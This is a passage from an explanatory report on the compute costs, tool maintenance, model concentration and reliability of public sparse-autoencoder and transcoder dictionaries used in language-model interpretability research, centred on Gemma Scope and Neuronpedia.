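Suppose a student rents one H100 to train an SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs of this width. An activation has 2,304 numbers, so the encoder and decoder have 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 ≈ 75 million weights. With the same operation counts as before for the 2.6-billion-parameter model and the SAE, the total is:

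$$\underbrace{2 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9})}_{\text{running Gemma: } 2.1 \times 10^{19}} \; + \; \underbrace{6 \times (7.5 \times 10^{7}) \times (4 \times 10^{9})}_{\text{training the SAE: } 0.2 \times 10^{19}}$$

At 40% of the processor's peak speed, this takes about 16 hours and costs $43 to $63 at the rental prices used earlier. Generating activations takes more than 90% of that time. Software that stops at the middle layer, instead of running the whole model, would finish in about 7 hours. Less efficient software that runs the whole model at 10% of peak speed would take more than two and a half days and cost $170 to $250.

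Running the model takes most of the compute time, so training several dictionaries from the same run takes little more time than training one. The table applies the same assumptions to larger projects, and its last row repeats the earlier estimate for Gemma Scope.

| Project | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B | 16 | $43–63 |
| Five SAEs there, at different sparsity levels | 21 | $57–84 |
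| A transcoder for each of the 26 layers, trained together | 48 | $130–190 |
| SAEs at three places in all 26 layers, in three runs of the model | 139 | $380–560 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 44,000 | $120,000–176,000 |

Repeating Gemma Scope would take five years on one H100, but training a basic set of transcoders for a 2-billion-parameter model would take only two days. With such a set, circuit-tracer can draw graphs for a small model that nobody has supported yet. These narrow transcoders would leave more errors than the best public ones, and a beginner would probably need to repeat the training a few times, but many university groups could do this.

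Training transcoders for larger models takes more GPUs at once as well as more time. The same set for Gemma 2 27B would take about 270 GPU-hours and cost $740 to $1,080. The model and transcoders together would need about 165 GB of memory during training, so the group would have to rent at least three H100s and split the work among them.

Adapting an existing SAE to a fine-tuned model takes almost no compute by comparison. On Gemma 2 2B, the 5 million tokens that Kissane and colleagues used would take the H100 about a minute, so researchers with any GPU have little reason to rely on an untested base SAE. Checking that the adapted features still match their labels is harder.

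Training separate SAEs for 20 checkpoints of a model this size would cost about $870 to $1,270, but their features wouldn't match by number. Feature 500 in one SAE may be unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Starting each SAE from the previous one costs less and may keep more features aligned, though Gupte and colleagues' results are a reason to check.

### How quickly fixed costs are falling

Individual researchers already train dictionaries for new models. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, and one by Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B. Adam Karvonen had contributed SAEs for four Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes Karvonen's and Cywiński's SAEs as middle-layer, with a single layer listed for each model.

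Training an SAE on a single layer costs little, even for a large model. If an SAE for Olmo 3 32B trains on 800 million tokens, as Kissane and colleagues' SAE for Mistral did, generating the activations from a middle layer takes about 18 hours on an H100 and costs $49 to $72. Single-layer SAEs are enough for finding and steering features but not for circuit tracing, so these releases have expanded the list of supported models much more than the range of studies possible on each model.

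Small groups also train SAEs for a single paper. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its own SAEs on two small Qwen3 models, using the default settings of the free library sparsify. *Resa* (2025), which used SAEs to bring out reasoning ability in a small model, found little benefit from starting with a general-purpose SAE. The average score on reasoning tests was 47.28% with a general-purpose SAE adapted to the task's data and 47.36% with an SAE trained on that data from scratch.

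*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the second Alibaba team, describes training a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders as highly resource-intensive. The team covered every layer of its 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

Better training methods should further reduce the compute needed. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has published a library for training cross-layer transcoders with few GPUs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained ordinary SAEs to also preserve the model's predictions, but only during the last 25 million tokens of training. This reduced the damage to those predictions by 20–50% and took much less compute than earlier methods, which did this throughout training.

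A dictionary for a small model can also serve as a starting point for training one on a larger model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* learns a simple map from one model's residual stream to the other's and uses it to convert the SAE's weights. Starting from the converted SAE reduced the compute needed for training on the larger model by up to 50%. If this works widely, releasing a dictionary for one model will also reduce the upfront compute needed for larger related models. That strengthens the case for sharing, but researchers would still need at least half of the training compute for each larger model.

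One example is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens in about six hours and trained an SAE on them. It then used the SAE's features to steer the model's written reasoning during generation.

Goodfire adapted SGLang, a program for serving models to many users quickly. SGLang mixes tokens from different texts in one batch, cuts long texts into chunks and spreads the model over eight GPUs, so activations saved directly from a layer would be jumbled. Goodfire's version copied the activations into spare GPU memory, moved them to disk in the background and used a record of each token's origin to put the texts back together. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten machines ran at once.

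The work took about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,300 to $1,900 at H100 prices, and one machine could have done it in two and a half days. The activations took up 33 TB, which would cost about $600 a month to store at Google Cloud's list price. These sums are modest for a laboratory, so it is hard to argue that only the largest companies can study a model of this size. However, saving activations from every layer would multiply the storage, and the engineers who adapted the software may well have cost more than the GPUs.

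Even with a released dictionary, a group that wants to test new prompts still has to run the model somewhere. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two free SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The SAEs save a group from training its own, but at 8 bits per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold.

### Who maintains the tools, and what happens if they stop

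Dependence on a few providers is a separate problem from the cost of compute. Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode also takes public donations through Ashgro, which handles the money for it. Having several funders is safer than having one, but the site hasn't always had several. Early on, when the site was a game, Lin personally paid some of the bills while a three-month grant was running out.

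A few companies also supply much of what Neuronpedia offers. Of the nine releases featured on its front page in late November 2026, seven came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme or Google DeepMind. Anthropic is therefore both a funder and a major supplier, though this doesn't give it control of the site, which also hosts work by universities, competitors and volunteers. Outsiders still depend on a company's decision to publish a method or to train dictionaries for its models. Google DeepMind, for example, would have to decide to produce a third Gemma Scope.

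The software depends on even fewer people. In its 2026 newsletters, Neuronpedia credits Michael Hanna with updates to circuit-tracer, David Chanin with updates to the SAE library SAELens, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman with updates to nnsight. Others contribute to these projects, but if a tool's main developer left, it could end up unable to load the next generation of models.

Users could keep most of the existing resources if a provider stopped offering them. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope's weights under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and share them with credit. The Gemma 2 models are licensed separately, under Google's own terms. Neuronpedia's code is also free to reuse, and Lin and Chanin direct users to bulk exports of the labels and example texts. The full collection is a little over 5 TB, so storing a copy would cost about $100 a month at the same list price.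 Some of the dictionaries are also on Hugging Face, including Decode's for Qwen 3.5.

Researchers who download the files still need machines to run the models. A free Colab GPU is enough to run circuit-tracer on Gemma 2 2B, but replacing NDIF's access to Llama 3.1 405B would be much harder, because a group would have to pay for the processors itself.

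## Whether the releases steer research toward a few models

A researcher who wants to study a model without a dictionary can train one, but it's usually easier to switch to a model that already has one. Anyone can generate an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B in seconds, while a model with no transcoders may take weeks of preparation first, so many people will pick Gemma even if they have no special interest in it. Later researchers then have a second reason to pick it, because they want to compare their results with earlier ones.

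The price of rented processors probably explains only a little of this. By the earlier estimate, a basic set of transcoders for a 2-billion-parameter model costs less than $200 to train. The time needed to set up the training and check the features is probably a bigger deterrent.

Some released dictionaries take extra work to use, which gives researchers short on time a reason to stay with Gemma. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) mainly studies Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE from Gemma Scope. When the team added Llama 3.1 8B, their software library didn't automatically apply Llama Scope's thresholds or rescale the activations as its SAEs require. They added both steps themselves, and warn that the feature strengths are useless without them. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) needed a smaller workaround to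 load an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B, while its Gemma Scope SAE loaded through the standard library.

An old model can stay in use for years because its released SAEs give researchers a baseline for comparison. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) tests a new SAE design, BeFOND, on Gemma 2 2B, a model from 2024. With 524,000 features, BeFOND matched the released Gemma Scope SAEs on sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can identify a concept. BeFOND reached this result after about 6 million tokens of training, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. To make the same comparison on a newer model without released SAEs, the researchers would have had to train the 8-billion-token SAEs as well as their own.

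The models covered by one release can also limit which models later tools support. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope's transcoders only for Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic used those transcoders for its first public Gemma graphs, and at launch Neuronpedia could draw new graphs only for that model. Google DeepMind's decision in 2024 therefore largely determined which model Neuronpedia's visitors could study with Anthropic's method in 2025.

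### Which models have public dictionaries

In late November 2026, 33 of the 43 models listed on Neuronpedia's front page were versions of Gemma or Qwen. Circuit tracing depends on these two families even more. In May 2026, Hanna and colleagues listed ready-made transcoders for 18 models, 16 of them Gemma or Qwen. Both counts treat each size, and each base or instruction-tuned version, as a separate model.

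| Developer | Models on Neuronpedia | Models with ready transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 12 | 5 |
| Meta | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
| Ai2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 |
| EleutherAI | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 18 |

Counting individual models makes the choice look narrower than it is. Google's 21 models on Neuronpedia come from three generations of Gemma. If each generation counts once, the site covers 15 kinds of model, of which seven are Gemma or Qwen. But a listed model can have anything from a full suite to an SAE on a single layer. Some prominent families are also missing. Neuronpedia lists no Mistral models, for example, although public SAEs exist for Mistral-7B.

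Neuronpedia covers new models better than large ones. Thirteen of its 43 models belong to the recent Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 generations, but only Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are much larger than 32 billion parameters. The models on the May 2026 list of ready-made transcoders all came out in 2024 or 2025, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. Goodfire trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about 37 times as many.

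### Which models researchers study

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of the models that dictionary researchers use. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026. At least 64 of them (46%) used or compared existing dictionaries instead of making a new one their main contribution. Many researchers therefore depend on dictionaries that others have trained, but the survey doesn't break the studies down by model. The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how capable the studied models were, not which families they came from.

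In the survey of SAE studies, 55 of those that adopted an existing dictionary used it to change a model's behaviour or build a system, and only 7 traced how one part of a computation depends on another. This difference may partly reflect which dictionaries are available, since SAEs have been released for many more models than transcoders have. But circuit tracing is also harder, so the shortage of transcoders may not be the main reason.

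A broader count gives different results for which models are popular. *Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to collect 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families were the most studied. Gemma wasn't among them, and Neuronpedia has no models from one of those three families. However, researchers submitted papers for the 2025 conference only about two months after Gemma Scope came out. The catalogue also covers every kind of finding about a model's behaviour, and most of these need no dictionary. It is more useful as a picture of the field before the suites could have had much effect.

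The models a paper studies can depend closely on which SAEs have been released. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models whose SAEs Neuronpedia hosts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares seven models, a wide range for this kind of work, using SAEs from five earlier releases. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses only two sizes of Gemma 3.

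The standard models can also be the right choice for a research question. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether machine-written feature labels still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes. The team chose public models, SAEs and labels because they wanted to check the tools other researchers use.

The table lists these five papers and four others from June to October 2026, all of which use at least one released dictionary. All nine use Gemma, but they came from searches that named Gemma and other supported models, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate Gemma's share of the field.

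| Paper | Month in 2026 | Gemma models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | June | Gemma 3 1B, 12B, 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | July | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1, a DeepSeek-R1 model |
| *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* | July | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
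| *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* | August | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | August | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* | October | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* | October | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
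| *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* | October | Gemma 3 1B, 4B | None |
| Vafaii and colleagues | October | Gemma 2 2B | None |

Six of the nine papers use Gemma 2, including two of the four from October, more than two years after its release. Llama 3.1, released the same summer as Gemma 2, also appears in six. None of the nine uses Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 or Olmo 3, although Neuronpedia lists all three. A larger sample might well include papers that do, but researchers clearly don't drop a model quickly once it has a full set of dictionaries.

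### Other reasons for the concentration

Interpretability researchers were already concentrating on a few models before anyone released a large suite. Two well-known early circuit studies, both cited by Hanna and Ameisen, traced how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence and how it compares two numbers. Researchers also reused models to keep results comparable. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced a study of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B on the same two models, then added Llama 3.1 8B.

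Research on grammar was at least as concentrated. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58%. The number of these papers peaked in 2022, two years before Gemma Scope, so feature dictionaries can't explain the concentration. The review suggests that researchers favoured BERT because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions. Gemma 2 2B has similar advantages for people who study features.

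Hardware also limits which models researchers study. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which doesn't use dictionaries, covers seven well-known model families. It uses the largest model from each family's latest release that would run on one Nvidia A100. Neuronpedia supports four of these models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B) but doesn't list the other three (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B). *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, was run on a single 48 GB processor and uses Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

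Some methods need so much memory that they are practical only on the smallest models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit-finding method couldn't run on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B even with 80 GB of memory, which left GPT-2 Small. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests its method on GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1.4B. Limited hardware can explain much of the preference for small models, but not why dictionary researchers so often choose Gemma over other models of the same size.

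A model's popularity can also be the reason it gets a dictionary. Someone training a dictionary will naturally pick a model that people already want to study. Hanna and Piotrowski had transcoders ready for five sizes of Qwen3 by November 2025, before Alibaba released Qwen-Scope. Several of the SAEs that volunteers contributed to Neuronpedia are also for Gemma or Qwen.

A comparison of research before and after a release could help to separate these causes. Gemma 2 2B is a poor test case because Google released it on the same day as Gemma Scope. Gemma 3 is better, since it came out in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 followed in December. For those nine months, researchers could study the model but had no full suite for it. Suppose $G$ is the number of interpretability papers on Gemma 3, and $C$ is the number on a model of similar age and size that never got a suite. The estimated effect of the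 release is

$$(G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

If papers on Gemma 3 rose from 40 to 100 and papers on the other model rose from 30 to 45, the release would account for about 45 of the 60 extra Gemma 3 papers. Subtracting the other model's increase of 15 removes growth that both models would have had anyway.

This would still leave open whether the release had drawn research away from other models. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, 20 of them on Gemma. If a new suite leads to 50 extra papers on Gemma from students who would otherwise have written nothing, Gemma's share rises from 20% to 47%, but there are still 80 papers on other models. Gemma's share would also be 47% if there were no extra papers and 27 of the other 80 were on Gemma instead, but that would leave only 53 on other models. To tell these cases apart, someone would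 need to count the papers on unsupported models as well as measure Gemma's share.

### What research on small models can miss

The supply of transcoders limited which models Hanna and Ameisen could examine in their study of planning. They traced circuits in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, because ready-made transcoders covered those sizes. They had no transcoders for Qwen3-32B, so they could only test its outputs. They chose one family partly to isolate the effect of size, but they say that comparing families would be valuable and that a lack of transcoders for similarly capable models was holding back such comparisons.

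Their definition of latent planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to output that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to output earlier words that fit the later one. For example, a model does both if its representation of "accountant" causes it to output "an" and then "accountant".

One set of tests used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Another used 360 subtraction problems, such as four of five dogs leaving, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number left. In both sets, the problems with the less common answer were the real test, since a model could get the rest right by always choosing the common one.

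| Qwen3 model | Correct when the answer is "an" | Correct when the answer is "is" | Active planning features when the answer is "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never | Seldom any |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | Far fewer when it fails than when it succeeds |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always | Far fewer when it fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many, whether it succeeds or fails |

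The smallest models could compute that one dog was left but didn't use that to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Someone who studied only the two smallest Qwen3 models would have found few planning features and no correct uses of "an", and could reasonably have concluded that Qwen3 doesn't plan. Studying only the 14B model would have revealed planning, but not the incomplete version of the same mechanism in the 4B and 8B models. When Neuronpedia first offered attribution graphs, the only model available was Gemma 2 2B, which is close in size to the 1.7B Qwen3 model. Gemma 2 2B may not have the same limits as Qwen3, and Hanna and Ameisen cite work by Nainani and colleagues that looks for planning in it on coding tasks. But a negative result from a model of that size would be weak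 evidence about larger ones.

Results also depended on the model's version and the language. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base versions of Qwen3 used "an" correctly more often than the instruction-tuned versions. On the subtraction problems, however, only the instruction-tuned models learned to use "is" reliably. In a Spanish test of "el" and "la", no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features.

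Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines and asked for second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the expected rhyme and boosting those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning.

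The researchers then tested whether the earlier words in the line also led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word and had each model complete the line again, still steering it toward the new rhyme. The models were no more likely to produce that rhyme after the line written under steering than after the original line. This suggests that they selected a rhyme without building the line around it. That fits a circuit in the larger models, where features for the approaching line break make the model attend back to the first line and copy its rhyme near the end of the second.

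Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do more than Qwen3 when writing rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found that after a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line that led up to that word. Qwen3 may lack this ability because its models are smaller, or because Alibaba trained them differently. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the results of one open family. With transcoders for several families at about 14 billion parameters, they could at least see whether models of the same size behave alike.

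Repeating the experiments on a second model family would have taken little extra compute. Hanna and Ameisen report that their experiments take about a day on one Nvidia H200 and can run more slowly with 40 GB of GPU memory.

### Whether findings recur in other models

Concentration does less harm if what researchers learn from one model holds for others. The Dallas circuit is encouraging because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, the two-step circuits in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger and more capable model. The label tests in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gave similar results on three sizes of Gemma 3. The general pattern also held on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture and SAEs that another group trained in a different way.

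Other findings carry over only in part. Dong and colleagues reported that a probe on Llama 3 8B could predict which animal the model was about to introduce into a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored close to 0.6. The other Qwen3 models, including the 14B one, scored below 0.5, so neither model size nor family explains the differences well.

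The researchers also checked whether the models used the information the probe had found. They copied the activations from the end of one prompt into another, at every layer. In every model they tested, this produced the first prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The probe's success on several models was therefore poor evidence that those models shared a planning mechanism. Studying more models helps only if researchers also run causal tests on each one.

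Comparisons between methods may be especially likely to change from model to model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability methods find it. The team built 61 of them, with three kinds of behaviour, two base models and seven training methods, and examined them with four techniques. The training methods that made a behaviour easiest to find on one base model were rarely the same on the other. A researcher who tested only one base model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which methods work.

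*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because organisations build them for particular research or commercial purposes. Adding models at random therefore wouldn't fully solve the problem. The right model depends on the question. For instance, researchers can use Pythia, which has versions from repeated training runs, to test whether a circuit appears every time a model is trained. Gemma and Qwen are better suited to questions about size, since each has dictionaries for many model sizes.

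Sometimes a second prompt template is a more useful next test than a second model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B that improved a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by only 3 with another. Testing only the first template would have given a misleading result even for that model. Testing more than one model family is still important. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists a failure to test across architectures among the field's common weaknesses, and warns that lessons from small models and simple tasks may not transfer to realistic settings.

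These results suggest that concentrating research on a few models is a smaller problem for studying simple abilities that small and large models share, such as recalling a state's capital. It is a more serious problem for studying abilities that appear only in larger models, and for claims that one method is better than another.

### How easily the choice can widen

Better software has removed part of the barrier. As Hanna and colleagues note, circuit-tracer's nnsight option supports most models on Hugging Face, but each model still needs its own transcoders. Code written for one architecture works for every model size, but Hanna and Piotrowski had to provide a separate set of transcoders for each of five sizes of Qwen3.

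Volunteers' SAEs for Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS also let researchers study models other than Gemma and Qwen, though mostly their features rather than their circuits. Researchers can train their own SAEs when they want to compare models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, but its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on a different mix of web text and chats, so the team probably trained them for the study.

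If training feature dictionaries starts to require much less compute, the existing suites will have less influence over which models researchers choose. BeFOND trained on 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what Gemma Scope used. However, Vafaii and colleagues report that saving for only one layer of one model, and BeFOND refines its features over several steps for each activation, while an ordinary SAE needs only one. Because BeFOND is an SAE, it also wouldn't supply the transcoders that attribution graphs need.

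Some questions don't require a dictionary. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers could look for planning with probes, as Maar and colleagues did for rhyme across several models. But each new task needs a new probe, and a probe can't show the intermediate steps that a circuit shows.

The comparison between model families that Hanna and Ameisen wanted has become easier. The May 2026 list of transcoders includes Gemma 3 12B and 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, so researchers could repeat the planning tests on models roughly the size of Qwen3-14B. To include a Llama, Mistral or Olmo model of that size, they would still have to train the transcoders themselves.

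## Whether a shared dictionary gives reliable results

If a hundred studies use the same feature dictionary, any fault in it affects all of them, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each dictionary independently has a 20% chance of a fault that makes a particular false claim look true. If three groups test the claim, the chance that such faults mislead all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if they trained their dictionaries separately, and 20% if they share one.

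This calculation assumes that the faults arise by chance in separate training runs. SAEs do have such faults, but they also have faults caused by the training method. Those would probably appear in all three dictionaries, and the groups would agree on the same wrong answer.

### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. To test how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Features have no fixed order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions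 and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Only 42% of the features passed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and on average about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a model may represent a concept even if a researcher can't find a feature for it in one released dictionary.

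DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope. Balagansky and colleagues had reported successfully matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed. Repeating the analysis on the released files could not have revealed any such dependence.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results in a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar direction. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Paulo and Belrose used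 larger SAEs and a stricter definition of a match.

Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. As a group, the unstable features still covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into features differently.

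Seed dependence is therefore a bigger problem for a paper about one numbered feature than for a paper about a dictionary's overall behaviour. Longer training helps, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, roughly the amount used to train Gemma Scope's SAEs. Instability also depends on the SAE's design. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, had 3–5% unstable features, while TopK SAEs had 5–12%. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree less as they get wider, and many released dictionaries are much wider than those Gerasimov and colleagues studied.

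Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that better tuning can't remove the problem because an SAE's training objective uses only one layer's activations and doesn't require the features to fit how the next layer transforms them. They propose a set of numbers describing those transformations and prove that repeated estimates of these numbers will agree under certain conditions. They concede that the numbers don't break the model into readable concepts and so can't replace a dictionary.

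### Split, absorbed and missing features

Two dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly but split them into different features. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "starts with a capital" as (0, 1). Dictionary A has a feature for each of these directions, while Dictionary B has features at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Word | Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
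|---|---|---|---|
| lion | (3, 0) | "starts with L" at 3 | "lowercase l" at 3 |
| Lisbon | (3, 4) | "starts with L" at 3 and "capital" at 4 | "uppercase L" at 5 |

A researcher can remove the letter L from both words by suppressing one feature in dictionary A, but has to suppress two in dictionary B. A researcher who knew about only one of those two would think the model treats the words differently. Training can favour B because it represents "Lisbon" with one active feature instead of two.

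In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this split in Gemma Scope. In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, feature 7112 responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to words that start with a capital "L". They don't consider such splits a serious problem, since both features are easy to find.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which represents the word "short", carries the first-letter information instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the model's preference for the answer "S" fell sharply. They then removed the part of the feature's direction that represented "starts with S" and repeated the test. Switching off what remained had no significant effect, so the removed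 part was responsible for the earlier drop.

The pressure to use few features causes this. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues made a general feature active 25% of the time and a specific one active 5% of the time, always alongside the general one. Representing them separately would take 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features on average. The SAE instead learned to include the general concept in the specific feature's direction, so the general feature did not have to activate when the specific one did. This reduced the average to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 with no loss of accuracy.

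Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Training with another seed probably wouldn't either. Absorption would be especially dangerous in a feature meant to detect deception, because examples of the feature working correctly don't show which cases it misses.

A dictionary may have no feature for some concepts. Wider SAEs contain features that narrower ones lack, and McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many known features SAEs recover. They created artificial activations of 100 numbers by mixing 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained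 about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This was a severe test, since about 20 features were active in each vector of 100 numbers, far more crowding than in a real model's activations. It is still good evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately while missing features, and that rare concepts are the most likely to be missed.

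Transcoders may recover a model's own units better than SAEs do. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, making most neurons easy to interpret. A good dictionary for this model should recover the directions its neurons write. On average, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the neuron's direction, compared with 0.465 for the closest SAE feature. Many of the transcoder's features were still some way from the neurons' directions.

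### Tests with random models and random features

A feature with an accurate label may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. A language model labelled a sample of 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to predict where the features would be active. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, though small models showed a clearer gap.

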